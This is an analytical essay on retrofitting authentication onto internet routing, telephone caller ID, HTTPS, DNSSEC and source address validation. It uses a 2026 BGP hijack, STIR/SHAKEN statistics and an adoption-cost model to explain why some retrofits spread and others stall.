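A ROA specifies which network may originate an address block, but validation can't establish that this network sent the announcement. The origin is just a number in the path, and an attacker can put the authorized network's number there.

On 28 August 2026, at 20:57 UTC, a route appeared for 162.55.80.0/24. The block lies inside Hetzner's /16 and included servers of Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual machines. The path ended with the network numbers 6204, 62390 and 24940. The last is Hetzner's, but Hetzner hadn't sent the announcement. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, concludes that it probably came from network 62390, the Romanian hosting company NexonHost, because either someone had broken in or a customer had exploited weak controls. Network 6204, NexonHost's transit provider Zet.net, passed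 it on to the rest of the internet.

Hetzner had signed a ROA for the /16 with a maximum length of 24. The forged route had the right origin and was a /24, so it passed validation. Hetzner was announcing only the /16, so the forged route had no competing /24. While the hijack was active, about 72% of the 368 routers in one monitoring system were sending traffic for the block through NexonHost, according to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026). That figure approximates the share of networks affected, not the share of traffic. The forged route also repeatedly disappeared and came back.

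Softaculous reported the hijack to Hetzner. About twelve hours after the hijack began, Hetzner itself announced the /24. Routers now had two routes to a block of the same size, so they chose between them by other criteria, such as path length. Within minutes, nearly all of them had returned to Hetzner. Hetzner withdrew its /24 that afternoon. The forged route was back by about 20:00 UTC and lasted until the next morning, when Hetzner announced the /24 again.

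### A genuine certificate over a hijacked path

To plant a malicious update, the attacker needed a certificate as well as the diverted traffic. Virtualizor's update program uses an encrypted connection, and the server has to present a certificate, which is meant to show that the server controls the domain name. The attacker obtained one from Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority.

A certificate authority usually tests whether an applicant controls a domain by asking for a small change to the domain's website and checking for it over the internet. In this case, Let's Encrypt's request followed the hijacked route to the attacker's server, which returned the expected response. The certificate covered 26 domain names and appeared in public logs 33 minutes after the first forged announcement, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped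 Malware* (2026).

*Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* had described this weakness years earlier, and attackers used it against a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange in 2022. Let's Encrypt already defended against it by running the same test from five places on the internet and requiring a quorum of them to agree. That works when a hijack reaches only some of those places, but this one had spread so widely that a quorum of them reached the attacker's server.

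The certificate was cryptographically sound, but Let's Encrypt had issued it based on a connection that BGP had routed to the wrong machine. Authentication added at one layer can fail this way whenever it relies on evidence from an unauthenticated layer below. Virtualizor's update program didn't yet verify its updates. A signature on the update file would have avoided the problem, because the program could have checked it with a key it already held, whichever server supplied the file.

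Softaculous believes only a handful of servers received the malicious update, but it can't list them because the requests went to the attacker's machine and never reached Softaculous's logs. Ipregistry cites one hosting provider that found the changes on 5 of its 34 machines.

### The argument over maximum length

Operators disagreed about how much Hetzner's ROA was to blame. In RIPE's *RTBH and RPKI* (2026), a discussion on a mailing list for European network operators, Antonis Chariton was willing to bet that the attack would not have happened if the ROA had covered only the /16. Bryton Herdes of Cloudflare argued more cautiously that the attack would have been much less effective.

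| Announcement | ROA with maximum length 24 | ROA with maximum length 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner's usual /16 | Valid | Valid |
| Forged /24 with Hetzner as origin | Valid | Invalid |
| Forged /16 with Hetzner as origin | Valid | Valid |
| Hetzner's own emergency /24 | Valid | Invalid |

With the stricter ROA, the attacker could still have forged a /16 route, but it would have competed with Hetzner's on path length and preference, and probably won only in some parts of the internet. Madory thinks this would have limited the spread enough for Let's Encrypt's multiple tests to catch the fraud.

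As the last row of the table shows, the looser setting let Hetzner announce a /24 in response without first signing a new ROA and waiting for other networks to fetch it. Holders who set exact lengths must update their ROAs whenever they change how they announce their blocks. The IETF nevertheless advises in RFC 9319 against using the maximum-length field except in certain circumstances. Ipregistry found that by 3 September Hetzner had reduced its own maximum to 16.

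James Bensley, of the network operator Inter.link, thought the real question was why the transit provider had accepted the route. Another participant pointed out that neither NexonHost's nor Zet.net's registered list of networks included Hetzner, and assumed that nobody had been filtering. A filter at Zet.net based on those lists would have stopped the forged /24 before it spread, and would have stopped a forged /16 too. Filtering is a better defence than changing the ROA, but Hetzner could not install a filter on Zet.net's network. It could change its own ROA without anyone's cooperation, which is a good reason to do so even though some forgeries would still be possible.

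Forged paths have also appeared in larger numbers. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes two networks that began announcing Chinese providers' address blocks under false origins in June. From 19 July they kept the real origins and forged the next step of the path instead, at one point for 1,294 China Mobile blocks. Origin validation can't detect this. Chinese holders were signing much of their address space that year, though it isn't clear that this caused the attackers to switch.

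### Checking the rest of the path

BGPsec, which the IETF standardised in 2017, protects the whole path. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, and the signature also covers the number of the network that will receive it. To forge the Virtualizor path under BGPsec, the attacker would have needed a signature from Hetzner on an announcement addressed to NexonHost.

Networks have barely deployed BGPsec, which signs the path a route takes. *BGP Hijacking Explained*, an introductory guide, still describes it as a future technology. Its design gives early adopters little reason to start. A network that hasn't upgraded can't pass the signatures on, so the protection lasts only along an unbroken chain of upgraded networks. Routers in those networks have to create and check signatures for a table of more than 1.6 million blocks. Adopters must also keep accepting unsigned routes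 from everyone else, so an attacker can send a route without signatures.

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) requires less. Each network signs a list of its providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Other networks check the paths they receive against these lists. In a route that comes from a customer or a peer (a network that exchanges traffic with another as an equal), every step away from the origin should lead from a customer to one of its providers. A step that contradicts a signed list makes the path invalid. If a step can't be checked because the network has published no list, the result is unknown, and the receiver doesn't reject the path for that reason.

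If Hetzner had published a list, a network checking ASPA at that point would have found that NexonHost wasn't on it and rejected the route. Neither NexonHost nor Zet.net would have had to take part, and even a single checking network would have gained some protection. ASPA therefore needs less participation than BGPsec to be useful, although its check is weaker. It has to allow one step between peers in a route that comes from a provider, because such a route may be legitimate. NexonHost's own customers could therefore still have accepted the forged path, which looks the same as one in which NexonHost and Hetzner are peers.

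Few networks publish ASPA lists, but the number is growing. Snijders (2026), in a review of 2025 for APNIC, counted 87 networks at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, and put the share in early 2026 at about 0.5%. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,136 on 16 November 2026, roughly 5% of networks. The rules for checking the lists were still a draft then, and Ipregistry reported in September that fewer operators were checking lists than publishing them.

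As with origin validation, counting networks understates how much their position matters. Zhang looked at 70 networks that had published a statement that they have no providers. Seven are large carriers that appear in paths to about 80% of all announced blocks, while 53 don't appear in any path. Of the fifteen networks most often listed as providers, nine publish no provider list of their own. For their customers, a signed record covers the first step of a path but not the next.

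Providers that use ASPA also still need to verify who their customers are. In July 2025, an attacker posed as a small Indonesian internet provider, using forged documents and a lookalike domain name, and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect a network under that provider's number. The attacker then announced some of LACNIC's addresses in three bursts of 5 to 20 minutes. Staff first heard of it from a user whose emails weren't arriving. APNIC believes that ASPA would have made the attack far harder, but it also advises carriers to call the contacts listed in the registry before connecting a new customer, and to stop accepting letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge.

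## Telephone calls: separate signalling and signed caller ID

Telephone companies first moved control signals to a channel that callers couldn't reach. This ended one kind of fraud but left caller ID easy to forge, and decades later the companies began signing it.

### Control tones in the voice channel

In the mid-twentieth century, American long-distance exchanges controlled calls with tones on the same lines that carried the conversations. A steady 2,600-hertz tone marked a line between two exchanges as idle. When the tone stopped, the far exchange got ready for a new call, and the near exchange sent it the number as a series of paired tones. The equipment responded to these tones whether they came from an exchange or a telephone.

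By the 1960s, hobbyists and fraudsters were using this to make free calls. A caller dialled a toll-free number and then played the idle tone into the telephone. The far exchange dropped the call as if the caller had hung up, but the local exchange, which kept the billing record, still showed a free call in progress. The caller could then play the tones for any number. People built small devices called blue boxes to produce the tones.

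AT&T, which ran most of the network, couldn't rely on keeping the tones secret, because its engineers had described them in a technical journal. In 1976 it began moving control messages to separate data links between exchanges. Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), an international standard from 1980, later became the usual way to do this. A modern line carries a caller's 2,600-hertz whistle to the other person as ordinary sound, and it has no effect on the network's controls.

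Separate signalling was an architectural remedy, and the security writer Bruce Schneier has used it as a comparison for language models. It needed no cryptographic keys, and customers could keep their telephones. The telephone companies controlled the equipment at both ends of each line, so they could convert the network one line at a time. The fraud remained possible on the old lines until the companies replaced them.

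### What the separate channel left open

SS7 kept callers out of the control channel but did not authenticate the operators that used it. Its designers expected a small group of telephone companies that trusted one another, so networks generally acted on any well-formed message from a connected operator. Many more companies later gained access. In 2017, the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had used SS7 to redirect text messages containing customers' bank codes.

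Caller ID had a similar weakness. The calling number is a field in the message that sets up the call, and operators may pass along whatever number a customer's switchboard supplies. Nobody can change the field by playing tones, but the receiving operator can't tell whether the number is false. Internet telephony made forgery easy, because a program can place thousands of calls and choose a different number for each.

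Operators couldn't simply forbid customers to choose which number to display. A business may want to show its main number when calling from an outgoing-only line, for example, and US rules allow this.

### How a carrier signs a call

The United States now requires carriers to sign caller ID using a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The IETF developed STIR, and the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards body, worked with the SIP Forum on SHAKEN, which specifies how carriers should apply STIR. In 2019, Congress ordered carriers to adopt the standards by June 2021, with extensions for some. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, enforces the requirement. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) describes the procedure, which works only for calls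 carried over internet protocol (IP).

Suppose a clinic calls a patient who uses a different carrier:

1. The clinic's carrier considers what it knows about the clinic and the number to be displayed, and chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.
2. It creates a short token that includes the calling number and the level, and signs it with its private key.
3. It puts the token in a header of the message that sets up the call, with the address of the matching public key.
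4. Any carriers in between pass the header on.
5. The patient's carrier fetches the key and verifies the signature.

The token also contains the called number and the time, so an attacker who copies it can't use it to call other people, whereas a spammer can send one DKIM-signed email to thousands of people.

The clinic's carrier signs the call with its own key, for which it gets a certificate from one of eleven approved authorities. To get a certificate, the carrier must have a company number, a revenue form on file with the FCC and an entry in the FCC's database of carriers' plans against robocalls (automated calls, many of them illegal). A valid signature therefore identifies a carrier, and the attestation level is that carrier's own statement about its customer.

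| Level | Carrier can identify its customer | Carrier has verified the customer's right to the number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | The clinic shows a number that the carrier assigned to it |
| B (partial) | Yes | No | The clinic shows a number from another company, and the carrier hasn't checked it |
| C (gateway) | No | No | The call enters the country from a foreign network |

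Only the carrier that first puts a call onto the IP network may use A or B. If that carrier's customer is a reseller, a B can mean that the carrier knows the reseller but not the caller.

None of the levels shows that a call is honest. A fraudster who gives a carrier genuine identification and rents a number can properly receive an A, just as the owner of a lookalike domain can pass DMARC. A family member calling from abroad may get a C. The level also doesn't cover the caller's name, although people may assume it does. According to TransNexus' *FCC adopts proposed rules for presentation of caller name*, some carriers display a check mark or "[V]" on calls with an A. In October 2025 the FCC proposed allowing such marks only alongside a verified name.

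The patient's carrier must verify the signature but can largely decide how to use the result. Carriers generally feed the level into software that blocks calls or labels them as spam. An unsigned call can still go through.

### How many calls arrive signed

Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call-screening services to carriers, publishes yearly figures for the United States. TNS (2026) found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, and 93% of that had an A. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% was signed. The share signed between the largest carriers has barely changed from 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024) and 86% in 2024 (TNS, 2025).

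TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, counts the calls its customers receive from other carriers. The latest figures in the table come from its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of carriers. The figures for earlier months come from its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and a TransNexus submission that the FCC quotes.

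| Month | Signed on arrival | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% | | | |
| September 2025 | 38.0% | | | |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | 30.1% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 8.0% |

All the percentages are shares of calls received. The three levels don't add up to the total (they come to 47.5% in August), and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. The August total, five years after the legal deadline, was the highest TransNexus had recorded.

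The TNS and TransNexus figures are compatible. Large carriers have mostly modernised their networks, so signatures on calls between them are likely to survive. TransNexus covers a wider range of carriers and routes.

TransNexus also estimates that in August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of signed calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. A call with a C was therefore about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A, so the level carries some information. But calls with an A are far more common. By these estimates, every 10,000 calls received include about 54 robocalls with an A, 22 with a B and 62 with a C. A carrier that let every call with an A through unchecked would admit nearly 40% of signed robocalls.

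### When the carrier's statement is false

Some robocalls with an A-level attestation come from people who have a right to the number. Others have one because a carrier vouched for a number it hadn't checked.

In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used. The signatures were cryptographically valid, and the certificate correctly identified Lingo as the signer.

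Other evidence, of varying strength, suggests that the problem is common. The FCC quotes Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, as claiming that 48% of illegal calls have an A. Some of those attestations may be accurate, because an illegal call can come from a number that the caller has the right to use. The American Bankers Association found that, of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, more than half had an A or a B. An A on such a call is presumably wrong, but a B may be accurate, because it doesn't certify the caller's right to use the number.

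The clearest test comes from TNS, which looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. No customer can have a right to an invalid number, so an A on one of these calls must be wrong. TNS told the FCC that certain top carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and that other carriers gave one to 57% of theirs.

Some of these errors have innocent causes. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record that the numbers belong to the business. It may also buy its service through several layers of resellers. The ATIS standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and warns only that carelessness may hurt the carrier's reputation. A carrier also earns money from the calls it accepts. In December 2025, the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave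 an A to 88.1% of the calls they signed. By August 2026 this had fallen to 71%, and 27% got a C.

The body that governs STIR/SHAKEN can revoke a carrier's right to sign. According to the FCC, that body has permanently done so on its own initiative only when carriers failed to pay fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It has also acted after FCC enforcement decisions, and it told the FCC that some carriers accused of false attestations had corrected the problem. Supporters of ARC in email had similar trouble deciding whose signed statements to believe.

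### Signatures lost on older links

Many signatures never reach the carrier that is supposed to check them. The signed token travels in a header of the message that sets up an IP call. Older networks use other signalling, such as SS7, which has no such header, so the equipment that converts the message for an older link drops the token. A call can therefore lose its signature even though nobody has changed the number, unlike an email whose DKIM signature breaks because a mailing list edited the message.

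Suppose the clinic's carrier gives its call an A, and the call then crosses one older link on the way to the patient. The next carrier receives the number with no proof attached. If it signs the call again, it can use only a C, because it doesn't know the clinic. The patient's carrier then sees either no signature or the lowest level, and may label the call as spam. A single company in the middle can cause this even when the clinic's carrier and the patient's carrier have both deployed the retrofit correctly.

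It is unclear how many signatures disappear this way. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 57.2% of calls that may have been signed at the start arrive unsigned. But that figure is the share of all calls in TransNexus's data that arrived without a signature, so it includes calls that nobody signed. ZipDX, a telephone company that campaigns against robocalls, reported that the originating carrier had signed about 65% of the suspicious calls that investigators traced to their source. This suggests that many suspicious calls are unsigned from the start.

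TransNexus suspects that some carriers deliberately route calls over the older links to hide their identity, since the signature would otherwise show which carrier vouched for the call. ACA International (a trade group for debt collectors) and others told the FCC that scammers use this method so that their calls are less likely to be blocked. Intent is hard to prove, because a carrier can also choose an older link for being the cheapest route.

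### Carrying the signature across

In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers with older equipment either to convert to IP or to find another way to authenticate caller ID. It considered three ATIS-standardised methods for carrying the authentication information across an older link.

- In-band authentication: the carriers at the two ends of the link agree to include some of the token's information in the older signalling. Neighbouring carriers trust each other by contract, so every such link needs its own agreement.
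- Out-of-band authentication with several servers: a carrier publishes the token on an internet server, and another carrier further along retrieves it. The servers share information, so the two carriers don't have to use the same one.
- Out-of-band authentication with an agreed server: the carriers at the two ends of each older link choose a server together. Every carrier with an older link on the path has to use this method, or the token won't reach the end.

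The name "in-band" is confusing here because the information travels in the signalling, where a caller's voice can't reach it. According to ATIS, the first two methods work even if other carriers on the path have chosen a different one. They therefore suit partial deployment better than the third, which can fail if one carrier hasn't joined.

Carriers disagreed about whether to add authentication to the old links or replace them. NCTA, the cable industry's association, had argued in 2022 that requiring call authentication on older networks would remove the incentive to modernise them. The National Law Review reports that two other industry groups, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, asked for a firm deadline for converting to IP. NTCA, which represents small and rural carriers, supported the FCC's plan. Much of the disagreement is about cost. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers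 Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers support the move to IP but object to paying a disproportionate share while larger carriers benefit.

The FCC also regards full conversion as the best solution. In a separate proposal, the FCC (2025) suggested ending some of the older rules on how networks must interconnect by 31 December 2028. By May 2026, it had still not adopted the April 2025 plan. That month it proposed banning carriers from deliberately using older links when they could use IP, and asked whether it should instead require authentication on the older links.

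### The May 2026 proposals

The FCC's proposals of 20 May 2026 deal with both false attestations and missing signatures. They would write the three levels into regulation and specify what evidence a carrier needs before it gives a call an A. A carrier could give an A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer. A reseller could instead present a delegate certificate, issued by the company that supplied the number, to show that it may use the number. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not count.

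The carrier that signs a call may currently have to rely on a reseller's claim about who has the right to use the number. Delegate certificates would let the carrier check a statement from the company that controls the number.

The FCC would also forbid carriers from knowingly choosing a level that is too high or too low. A carrier might choose too low a level because, according to ZipDX, this can attract less scrutiny. Carriers could not sell higher levels or use lower ones to punish customers. Resellers that serve callers directly would have to choose the level themselves, because they are the ones who know the caller. But the larger carrier would still sign the call, and the FCC asks whether that carrier should have to sign an A it can't confirm.

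Another proposal would make enforcement much stricter by requiring carriers to block IP calls that arrive directly from another carrier with a US number and no signature, except for emergency calls and calls entering from abroad. The FCC reasons that every carrier with an IP network already has to sign, so a missing signature suggests a violation. Email receivers can't infer the same from an unsigned message, because nobody requires every domain owner to use DKIM.

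The blocking rule would not apply to calls that arrive over older links, so a dishonest carrier could stop using IP connections and send all its calls that way. The FCC raises this objection and answers it by combining the rule with the ban on deliberate use of older links and by requiring every intermediate carrier to sign unsigned calls when it passes them from an older link to an IP network. Those calls would then arrive with a C, which identifies the carrier that let them onto the IP network but doesn't restore the original carrier's statement.

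The proposals would also require carriers to investigate the companies that send them calls, including their owners, addresses and past violations. Meanwhile, Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November the FCC cut off eight carriers that had repeatedly failed to help investigators trace illegal calls, and gave all other carriers two days to stop accepting their traffic. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that six days later the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from obtaining US telephone numbers directly.

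## What makes a retrofit spread: web encryption, DNSSEC and source address checks

US telephone carriers sign calls because a regulator requires it. Most of the internet has no regulator with that reach, so a retrofit spreads only if website owners, network operators and software makers each decide it is worth the trouble. Web encryption has become nearly universal this way, but DNSSEC, which signs domain name records, covers a small minority of domains after twenty years. Most networks researchers have tested still let their own customers send packets with forged source addresses.

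### What each retrofit checks

When a browser connects to a bank over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, the server presents a certificate that links the bank's domain name to a public key. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key. Browsers have long warned users about bad certificates, but they also loaded pages over unencrypted HTTP, which has no certificate to check. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and that the share has barely changed since. For public sites alone, it is between 97% and more than 99%, depending on the operating system. The team also announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask users for permission before first opening a public site without HTTPS.

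DNSSEC protects the step before that, looking up the bank's network address in DNS. A domain's owner signs its records, and the checker starts from a key it already holds for the DNS root. The root's key authenticates the key of .com, which authenticates the key of example.com, which signs the address. The checking is usually done by a resolver, a server that looks up names on users' behalf. If a signature fails, the resolver withholds the answer and returns an error, as APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2026) puts validation at 36% in 2025 and secure delegation, in which a domain has an unbroken chain of keys up to the root, at 7%. An article on CircleID points out that the 36% depends largely on which resolver an internet provider uses, while the 7% reflects domain owners' choices.

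Source address validation checks individual packets. The sending computer fills in a packet's source address and can enter someone else's. An attacker can send small requests to thousands of servers in a victim's name, and the servers flood the victim with replies. BCP 38, a recommendation from 2000, is that each network should drop outgoing packets whose source address doesn't belong there. The operator already knows which addresses its customers have, so nobody has to publish anything. But a false address is hard to detect from networks further away, so the check has to happen near the sender.

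In *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 2,648 IPv4 networks in January 2026 and found that 11.0% consistently filtered outgoing packets and 85.8% did not filter them at all. Estimates depend heavily on which networks are tested. In *Spoofer*, a long-running project in which volunteers install test software, only about 20% of networks consistently let forged packets out. In *OSAVRoute*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested networks remotely without asking for their cooperation and found that 84.2% did. They suggest that people who volunteer for such tests tend to already care about the problem.

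### A threshold for adoption

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, treated the spread of a retrofit as a matter of costs and benefits. In a simple version of their model, a party adopts when

*b*₀ + *b*₁·*n* > *c*

Here *b*₀ is the benefit a party gets even if nobody else adopts, *n* is the share of parties that have already adopted, *b*₁·*n* is the benefit that grows with that share, and *c* is the cost of adopting. The tipping point is *n* = (*c* − *b*₀)/*b*₁. Ozment and Schechter drew the benefit as a curve that flattens as adoption grows, but a straight line is easier to work with and gives the same kind of trap.

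Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 websites, adopting costs each of them 6, and *b*₁ is 10. Ten are banks and shops with a lot to lose from fraud, so their *b*₀ is 8 and they adopt immediately. The other ninety have a *b*₀ of 2. When 10% of sites have adopted, an ordinary site would gain 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3, which is less than the cost, so it waits. It would gain 12 if every site adopted, but adoption stays at 10% because the tipping point for ordinary sites is 40%.

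| Illustrative change | Benefit and cost for the next ordinary site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 against 6 | Stays at 10% |
| Mandate covers 25 more sites | 5.5 against 6 | Stops at 35% |
| Mandate covers 35 more sites | 6.5 against 6 | Everyone adopts |
| Better tools cut the cost to 4 | 3 against 4 | Stays at 10%, but the tipping point falls to 20% |
| A free tool cuts the cost to 2.5 | 3 against 2.5 | Everyone adopts |
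| Cost of 4, and a mandate for 15 more sites | 4.5 against 4 | Everyone adopts |

A mandate that covers slightly too few parties therefore gets compliance from those parties and no one else. This is a risk for any partial mandate, including the rules for bulk email senders. A tool that reduces the work of adoption may also appear to have failed, even though it has made a later mandate much easier.

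Besides mandates and subsidies, Ozment and Schechter suggested getting groups to adopt together, bundling the retrofit with something immediately useful, and designing it so that a single organisation benefits from adopting it alone. SSH, a secure way to control remote computers, spread because a company that switched its own machines got nearly the full benefit at once, whatever other companies did. A later paper, *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services*, cautions that it is hard to predict when bundling will work.

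Engineers at the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, came to similar conclusions from case studies. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, found that a protocol succeeds most easily when the people who have to deploy it also gain the most from it. Early adopters should get some benefit even if the rest of the internet does nothing. They also concluded that good technical design has little effect on whether a protocol succeeds at first. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, added that the designers of many older protocols did not plan for a smooth change to a successor, which means a higher *c* in the model.

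### The cost of turning people away

Ozment and Schechter argue that authentication is harder to spread than most technologies because a receiver that starts rejecting unauthenticated messages also loses the legitimate ones among them.

The model can include this loss as *d*·(1 − *n*), where *d* is the loss from being cut off from everyone. A receiver then enforces only when *b*₀ + *b*₁·*n* > *c* + *d*·(1 − *n*). With the numbers for an ordinary site and a *d* of 10 (also illustrative), the tipping point rises from 40% to 70%.

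The loss mostly disappears if receivers can securely check which senders have adopted the retrofit. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would make this possible. For example, a domain could publish a signed statement that its website always used HTTPS, and browsers would then refuse unencrypted connections to it. One of their main arguments for DNSSEC was that it would help other retrofits spread in this way.

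### How much traffic a retrofit protects

Multiplying the share of senders who publish by the share of receivers who enforce still overstates protection if signatures get lost in transit, as they do on mailing lists and older telephone links. The product must also include the share of paths that preserve the evidence. If the three shares are independent, their product is the most that a retrofit can protect. For example, if 60% of senders publish, 50% of receivers enforce and 80% of paths preserve the evidence, protection is at most 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%, and residual spoofing lowers it further.

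The three conditions are often not independent. With the same shares, anywhere from none to 50% of traffic could meet all three, depending on how much they overlap. In US telephony they overlap a good deal, because the largest carriers both sign their calls and have the modern links that preserve signatures. Attackers have the opposite effect, because they look for senders and paths without protection.

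DNSSEC offers a rough test of whether the computers that ask for signatures are the ones that look up signed domains. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), a vendor's compilation, uses data from Cloudflare's large public resolver. In September 2026, 10.36% of queries were for signed domains, and 10.07% included a request for the DNSSEC data a computer needs to check signatures itself. If the two were independent, about 1.04% of queries would meet both conditions, but 0.54% were validated end to end, about half as many. Unless something else explains the gap, the computers that ask for signatures look up signed domains less often than other computers do.

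Users who don't ask for the DNSSEC data still get some protection when they look up a signed domain, because Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures itself before it answers. But they have to trust the resolver and their connection to it.

Even when a very high share of web visits is encrypted, users can still be attacked. Thompson and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit to send a user to a malicious page. If 98% of visits were encrypted and each visit were independent, someone making 100 visits would have an 87% chance of at least one unencrypted visit. The chance for a typical user is probably lower, because unencrypted visits are likely to cluster among people who return to the same old sites.

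### HTTPS: lower costs, then warnings

In 2006 HTTPS was stuck, much like the hundred websites in the example. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates, while .com alone had 40 million domain names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 and took some skill to install. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, so shops and banks had it, but few other sites did. In *Overview of Economic Models* (2013), Clayton still saw no tipping point.

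The cost then fell when Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates in late 2015, with software that could obtain and renew them automatically. Google also gave sites reasons to leave HTTP by favouring HTTPS sites in its search results and starting to label HTTP pages "Not Secure" in Chrome. By November 2016, more than half of the pages that desktop users loaded in Chrome came over HTTPS, according to the Chromium Blog (2016).

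This is what the model would predict, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The changes came within a few years of each other, and HTTPS already accounted for 30–45% of Chrome visits in 2015. The figures also count visits, not sites, so a few very popular sites could have shifted them substantially for unrelated reasons.

Google's caution about enforcement fits the model better. Since 2022, Chrome has had an optional setting that warns users before they open a site without HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues waited to make it the default until it would inconvenience few people. In a trial with a small percentage of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. In terms of the model, *n* was so close to 1 that *d*·(1 − *n*) was nearly zero. Even then, Google let users click through the warning instead of blocking the site.

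The last few percent are harder to explain. In the model, everyone adopts once adoption passes the tipping point, but the share of visits over HTTPS has been nearly flat since about 2020. Free certificates can't help with some of the remaining traffic. The address 192.168.0.1, for instance, refers to different devices on countless home and office networks, so no certificate authority can establish who owns it. But Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining HTTP traffic and found that for many, the change wasn't especially hard and "simply has not received attention". The model doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that people notice when adopting would benefit them.

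Automated traffic also lags in HTTPS use. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.60% of requests from people use HTTPS, compared with 87.80% of those from bots. Nobody sees a "Not Secure" label when a bot makes a request, so the label can't put pressure on the bot's operator.

### DNSSEC: little to gain and something to break

A domain owner who signs records protects only those users whose resolvers check them, and a resolver that checks gains only from domains that sign. In the model, *b*₀ is close to zero for both. HTTPS has probably reduced the benefit further. If a forged DNS answer sends a browser to the wrong server, that server normally still can't present a valid certificate for the bank. (The Virtualizor attacker could, but only by also deceiving a certificate authority.)

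The cost of signing a domain includes the risk of an outage. A validating resolver withholds any answer whose signature fails, so if the owner lets a signature expire or mishandles a key, people who use these resolvers can't reach the domain. This cost grows as more people use validating resolvers, because a mistake then turns away more visitors. The simple model leaves this out because it treats the cost, *c*, as fixed.

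Routine maintenance can also be slow. APNIC (2026) describes how operators replace the root's signing key, which no higher key can authenticate. They publish the new key, signed with the old one, then have to wait a long time for resolvers around the world to adopt it.

Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of mandates, bundling and subsidised software to be enough for DNSSEC to be widely adopted "by those who would benefit from it", though they were unsure how quickly. Much of this happened. The US government required DNSSEC for its own .gov domains and paid for free software. Jantzen and Thomassen say that the tools have improved enormously but that growth is very slow. Twenty years on, 7% adoption is hard to call widespread. One could defend the forecast by saying that few domain owners would benefit from DNSSEC, but then it predicted very little.

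Financial incentives do seem to increase adoption. Clayton reports that when the registry for Sweden's .se domains began charging less for signed domains, adoption jumped overnight. A discount is a private benefit that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. It also goes to the right party, whereas better software helps only owners who already want to sign. The number of signed domains is still rising elsewhere too. Verisign (2026), which runs .com, reported that the records linking signed domains to their parents increased by 795,410 between October 2025 and February 2026.

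The 36% figure for validation fits the model less well, since few users know what DNSSEC is and almost none would pay for it. The decision belongs to internet providers and companies with public resolvers, which can each turn on validation for millions of people at once and pay the cost only once. If *n* counts users, it can therefore rise quickly with very few decisions, while signing largely depends on millions of separate domain owners or the companies that manage their domains.

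### Source address checks: protecting other people

Source address validation has a more basic problem, because most of its benefit goes to other networks. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that there are 1,000 networks. Filtering costs a network 2 and gives it a benefit of 0.5, perhaps through fewer complaints. It also gives each of the other 999 networks a benefit of 0.01. The total benefit is about 10.5, five times the cost, but a network gains only 0.5 from its own filtering, however many others filter. *b*₁ is therefore zero, and there is no tipping point. CAIDA, the research group that runs Spoofer, calls the practice "categorically incentive-incompatible".

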